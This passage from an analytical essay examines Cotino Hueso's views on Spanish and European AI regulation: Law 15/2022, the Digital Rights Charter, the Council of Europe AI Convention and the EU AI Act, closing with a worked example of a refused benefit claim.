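Cotino identifies Law 15/2022, on equal treatment and non-discrimination, as the first explicit legislative result of the Charter. The law extends its protection against discrimination to AI. By his account, article 23 also obliges public administrations to introduce mechanisms that minimise bias in their algorithms and ensure transparency and accountability. The article's wording is weaker, stating only that administrations "favorecerán" (will favour) such mechanisms where technically feasible. It also promotes impact assessments and a quality seal for algorithms, without making either compulsory. Cotino calls the article innovative, but much of it shares the fault he found in the 2018 law, since it gives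 people affected by an algorithm little they can demand.

Valencia's transparency law of April 2022, which Cotino praised that year, is more precise. It requires the regional government to publish a list of the algorithmic systems that affect administrative procedures or public services. Each entry must explain in understandable terms how the system works, state its level of risk and give a contact point. The duty also covers systems that only assist officials, so it applies to some cases that the Charter's reservation misses. Anyone can check whether the government has published the list, though publishing it does not stop a bad decision.

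### Who would enforce digital rights

The Charter's section on guarantees affirms that people can seek protection from administrative authorities and courts under existing law. It also encourages self-regulation and alternative ways of settling disputes, and calls for a review of whether current procedural laws suit the digital environment. Cotino Hueso accepts self-regulation because it can adapt quickly to new technology, but insists that clear legal rules support it and authorise penalties for breaches. His 2019 integrity system already included sanctions, and here he makes their legal basis explicit.

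He also takes up proposals by Moisés Barrio, one of the Charter's drafters, to create an independent agency for digital rights or give wider powers to an existing one, such as the AEPD, which Cotino now heads. He thinks this would give people quick, expert protection without making them go to court. Barrio also proposes a specialised national court and, in the longer term, a separate branch of the court system for digital matters.

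The government has continued to look for ways to put the Charter into practice. In April 2024 the public body Red.es signed an agreement under which a group that included OdiseIA and Cotino's university was to propose legislative and other measures. Spain has also created AESIA, an agency to supervise AI. Cotino expected it to focus more on compliance with the EU's AI Act than on the rights of people affected by AI, although he thought compliance would make those rights easier to respect.

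## The Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

Europe adopted two binding laws on AI in 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the AI Convention in May, and the EU adopted the AI Act in June. Cotino welcomed the Convention for turning ethical principles into law, although he admitted that it contains few precise duties. The AI Act contains many such duties but leaves the ethical principles non-binding.

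Cotino Hueso (2023) assessed the Convention in *El Convenio sobre inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos, democracia y Estado de derecho* before the negotiators had finished it. The journal issue is dated 2023, but he submitted the paper in January 2024 and worked from a draft of 18 December 2023, which still offered alternative wordings for several articles. Some of the provisions he discussed are weaker or missing in the adopted text, the Council of Europe's *Convenio Marco del Consejo de Europa sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Derechos Humanos*.

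| Subject | Draft that Cotino used | Adopted Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy | Articles 6 to 10 | Articles 7 to 11 |
| Health and the environment | A principle in article 11 | Mentioned only in the preamble |
| Human review | Article 15 affirms its importance | Article 15 requires effective safeguards but does not name human review |
| Private companies | Three options | States must address the risks but choose how |
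| National security | Several options, none a total exclusion | States need not apply the Convention, but must respect international law |
| Uses incompatible with human rights | States set up mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or other measures | States assess whether they need a moratorium, a ban or other measures |

### From the muses to the stage

Cotino notes that Harvard researchers compared more than thirty of the main declarations on AI ethics and reduced them to a few common themes, such as privacy, accountability and human control. He thinks the Convention is an advance because it goes beyond soft law and regulates such principles. He writes that it passes "de las musas de la ética al teatro del derecho" (from the muses of ethics to the stage of law). He had also used this phrase in 2019, but his example of the stage then was a checklist that developers could ignore.

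Cotino Hueso had also become more impatient with declarations. He concludes that the Convention surpasses dozens of soft-law instruments that had become superfluous, innocuous and even tedious. But he does not say ethics was useless. In 2019 he expected it to supply ideas for later rules, and the Convention is a good example of that.

The adopted Convention has seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Most of them require each state to "adopt or maintain measures" to respect or ensure the principle. Article 8, for example, requires states to have transparency and oversight rules suited to the context and the risks, including rules on identifying AI-generated content, but each state decides what those rules are. The article on safe innovation is weaker because it only calls on states to allow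 controlled environments for testing AI.

### How a principle gains legal force

Cotino argues that even a broad principle can have a large effect once it is law. Judges and officials use legal principles to interpret unclear rules, resolve conflicts between rules and decide cases that no rule covers. He thinks this is especially useful for AI, where so much is uncertain. Ethics guidelines can also help with interpretation, but judges are free to ignore them.

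Once Spain ratifies and publishes a treaty, it becomes part of Spanish law, people can invoke it in court, and it prevails over conflicting statutes. Article 10.2 of the constitution also requires judges to interpret constitutional rights in line with the rights treaties Spain has ratified. Cotino quotes a 1991 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that such a treaty becomes, in a way, the constitutionally declared content of those rights.

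For example, article 14 of the constitution prohibits discrimination but does not mention algorithms. Article 10 of the Convention requires measures to ensure that activities involving AI systems respect equality. A judge who read the two together might conclude that a public authority has to check a program for bias before using it.

The Convention did not yet have this status in Spain in mid-2026. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. But the Convention takes effect only three to four months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. At the end of June, the EU's was the only ratification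 listed in Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, a Dutch government record of treaty actions.

Spain itself is not among the 21 signatories that the Council of Europe (2026) counted in June. EU agreements bind the member states, so Spanish courts would have to respect the Convention as EU law once it was in force. But article 10.2 refers to treaties ratified by Spain, and it is less clear whether that includes a treaty ratified by the EU but not by Spain. Cotino's strongest argument for the Convention's force in Spain may therefore depend on a further step by the Spanish government, or on the courts reading the article broadly.

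He also compares the Convention with data protection law, where principles have been central for more than thirty years. Article 5 of the GDPR lists principles such as collecting no more data than necessary. A company that breaches one of them commits an infringement, even if it breaks none of the more detailed rules. Cotino hopes lawyers will similarly derive concrete rules and duties from the Convention's principles.

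This comparison is only partly convincing. The GDPR applies to the organisations that process data and lets authorities fine them, whereas the Convention applies to states and provides for no fines. The history of data protection is more encouraging, because the EU and other states built more detailed laws on the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. The AI Convention could develop similarly, but data protection principles gained much of their force from those later laws.

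### Few duties and hardly any new rights

Cotino acknowledges the Convention's weaknesses. He calls it a treaty of minimum standards, with few duties and rights. By his count, the draft contains 31 statements that states will take "measures" of some kind and more than forty references to existing rights. The closest he finds to new rights are guarantees of documentation, notification and effective remedies. The draft bans no specific AI system, although the committee that prepared the negotiations had suggested some bans in 2021. It also lacks a hard enforcement mechanism. The member states meet in a conference to discuss problems and make recommendations, and the adopted text also requires them to report on what they have done.

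Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the changes between the convention's published drafts. The first drafts gave "AI subjects", the people affected by a system, rights such as access to records and human review, and also covered private companies directly. In July 2023, the negotiators removed the concept of AI subjects, most of these rights and the direct regulation of companies. Cotino found it ironic that the concept had disappeared just after the European Parliament, apparently following the Council of Europe's example, had proposed adding "affected persons" to the AI Act.

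*The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* (Hernández Ramos, 2025) explains why the text had to be so general. Hernández Ramos, a Spanish constitutional lawyer, chaired the Council of Europe's AI committee when he wrote the article. The negotiators included the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and some of them could not accept European doctrines such as the application of fundamental rights between private parties. The states also had to agree by consensus. The question of private companies nearly ended the negotiations, and the states settled it only on the evening of the last day, 14 March 2024.

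Hernández Ramos thinks the compromise was much better than having no treaty. He also argues that existing bills of rights were sufficient, so the treaty could rely on general principles without adding new rights. Cotino similarly advises exploring existing rights before creating new ones. But Hernández Ramos's argument does not explain why the negotiators also removed details that would have made existing rights easier to use.

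Stoyanova is more critical on this point. She argues that the Convention largely fails to spell out what human rights require of AI, although the study that preceded the negotiations had recommended doing so. Article 4, for instance, requires states to keep AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations but does not specify what those obligations are. The drafters assumed that human rights law would make the Convention's principles more precise, but how that law should deal with AI is still unsettled.

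She nevertheless agrees with Cotino that the principles can guide interpretation, and she identifies another way they could have an effect. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, which Spain has ratified. It could use the AI Convention's principles in the same way, and its judgments would then affect Spanish law whether or not article 10.2 covers the AI Convention. When Stoyanova wrote, however, the Court had not yet decided a case about harm from an AI system.

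### Assessing risks and supervising the assessors

Cotino considers article 16, on assessing and reducing risks, possibly the most important part of the Convention. States must take measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and likely the possible effects are, continue throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and take account of the views of people whose rights may be affected.

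Cotino connects this approach with the expert group's checklist and ethics by design. Unlike the checklist, article 16 is binding and requires states to ensure that someone assesses the risks. The Council of Europe also planned a non-binding method for these assessments, so soft law would still help people apply the duty.

He thought article 16 was particularly useful for the EU because it is not limited to "high-risk" systems, the category to which most of the AI Act's duties apply. He also thought the Convention should apply wherever it gave more protection than EU law, and based this on a clause that preserves existing rights. In the adopted text, that clause (now article 21) prevents states from using the Convention to reduce rights guaranteed elsewhere, but contains nothing about the Convention overriding weaker rules.

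The EU's plans make his reading even harder to defend. When it ratified the Convention, the EU declared that it would apply the principles and duties to private companies through the AI Act, with other EU law also contributing. Stoyanova quotes an earlier decision by the EU's governments that the Convention is to be implemented "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Article 16 will probably create few new duties for companies whose systems are not high-risk.

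But she warns that this does not necessarily mean the AI Act protects people better. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems in sensitive areas, including those that perform a "narrow procedural task" or only prepare an assessment. These terms are ambiguous, and she argues that the exceptions undermine the Act's risk classification. The Convention has no such categories from which a system could be exempted, but it also leaves states to decide how much to require of each system.

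Cotino Hueso's sharpest criticism is that AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, fails the independence criteria in both the Convention and the AI Act. Article 26 of the Convention requires each state to have an independent and impartial supervisory mechanism with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. He cites the agency's 2023 statute but does not explain how the agency falls short. A likely problem is that AESIA belongs to a government ministry, while the Convention's explanatory report calls for sufficient distance from the executive and the legislature.

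The final AI Act also requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, so the criticism still matters. The Convention gives people less help here than Cotino expected. His draft suggested, in square brackets, that they might be able to complain to the independent supervisor. The adopted text refers only to "competent authorities", which need not be the same body.

### The principles in the AI Act

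The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no list of ethical principles, and neither did the version that the EU's governments agreed on in December 2022. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed an article 4a that listed six principles for all AI systems. These closely matched the expert group's seven requirements but left out accountability. Cotino points out that Parliament described the principles in more detail than the Convention does, but stated that they created no new obligations under the Act. They were to influence technical standards and guidance instead.

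The final Act does not include the article. Recital 27 lists all seven of the expert group's requirements and describes them as non-binding ethical principles that should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Recitals help people interpret the Act but impose no duties. Article 95 encourages companies to adopt such codes voluntarily and mentions the EU's ethics guidelines as one possible source.

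The Act nevertheless makes much of what the principles require binding for high-risk systems. It has detailed articles on data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness, and a company that sells a high-risk system without adequate human oversight breaks the law. But environmental well-being is still largely left to voluntary codes. Cotino described roughly this relationship between ethics and law in 2019.

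He ends his 2024 article by saying that the Convention adds the "lyric" to the AI Act's "prose". The Act is methodical and precise, and gives companies and users concrete obligations. The Convention brings values, ethical principles and human rights into law, with an almost constitutional status and great potential for interpretation. Cotino admits that nobody can yet foresee how much of that potential it will realise, or when.

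The image fits awkwardly with his earlier one. Compared with ethics declarations, the Convention is the stage, where action takes place, but compared with the AI Act it is poetry. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the Convention binds states but usually leaves them to decide what to do. An EU citizen with a complaint about an AI system will generally need the AI Act.

Not all of the Act applies yet. Its bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Its rules on general-purpose AI models followed in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Most duties concerning high-risk systems were originally due to apply the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for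 systems used in areas such as public benefits.

### An illustration: a refused benefit

Suppose a woman in Spain applies to a national agency for income support. A program analyses her personal data and rates her application as probably fraudulent. An official who almost always follows the program's ratings rejects the application.

Under the ethics guidelines, she should be able to contest a decision made with AI, but she cannot require the agency to follow the guidelines.

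The Digital Rights Charter is not binding either, and its provisions do not help in her case. An official signed the refusal, which is enough to satisfy the "reservation of humanity". Under the Charter, officials should also explain their decision when they depart from a program's proposal, but this official followed the proposal.

The Convention would be more useful if it were in force and bound Spain. It applies fully to public authorities, and article 14 covers decisions that rest substantially on an AI system's output, even if a human formally makes them. Spain would have to ensure that she could get enough information to challenge the refusal and could complain to a competent authority. If Spanish law did not provide for this, she could ask a court to interpret her existing rights in light of the Convention, but she might not be able to rely on article 14 alone.

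Under the AI Act, programs that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits are normally high-risk. The agency could not avoid this classification by calling the rating merely preparatory, because the program profiles her and the exceptions in article 6(3) do not cover profiling. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the agency will have to tell her that it used such a system. She will also be able to demand a clear explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. She will be able to complain to the supervisory authority too, so its independence would matter to her.

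Under the GDPR, she can already ask for her data and have mistakes corrected, which might be enough if the program relied on an old address or someone else's income. Article 22 also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The agency would reply that a human decided, but in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Cotino welcomed that approach, and it could help her if the official had merely approved the rating.

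If article 22 applies, the agency needs a legal basis for automating the decision and safeguards for the people affected. She could also demand meaningful information about the program's logic. In 2025 the Court held that this means an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used a person's data. She could complain to the AEPD, which can find an infringement and order the benefits agency to correct it, but Spanish law does not let it fine most public bodies.

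None of these instruments entitles her to the money. To claim it, she would have to appeal against the refusal under ordinary administrative law, where an explanation of the rating could help her show that the agency was wrong.
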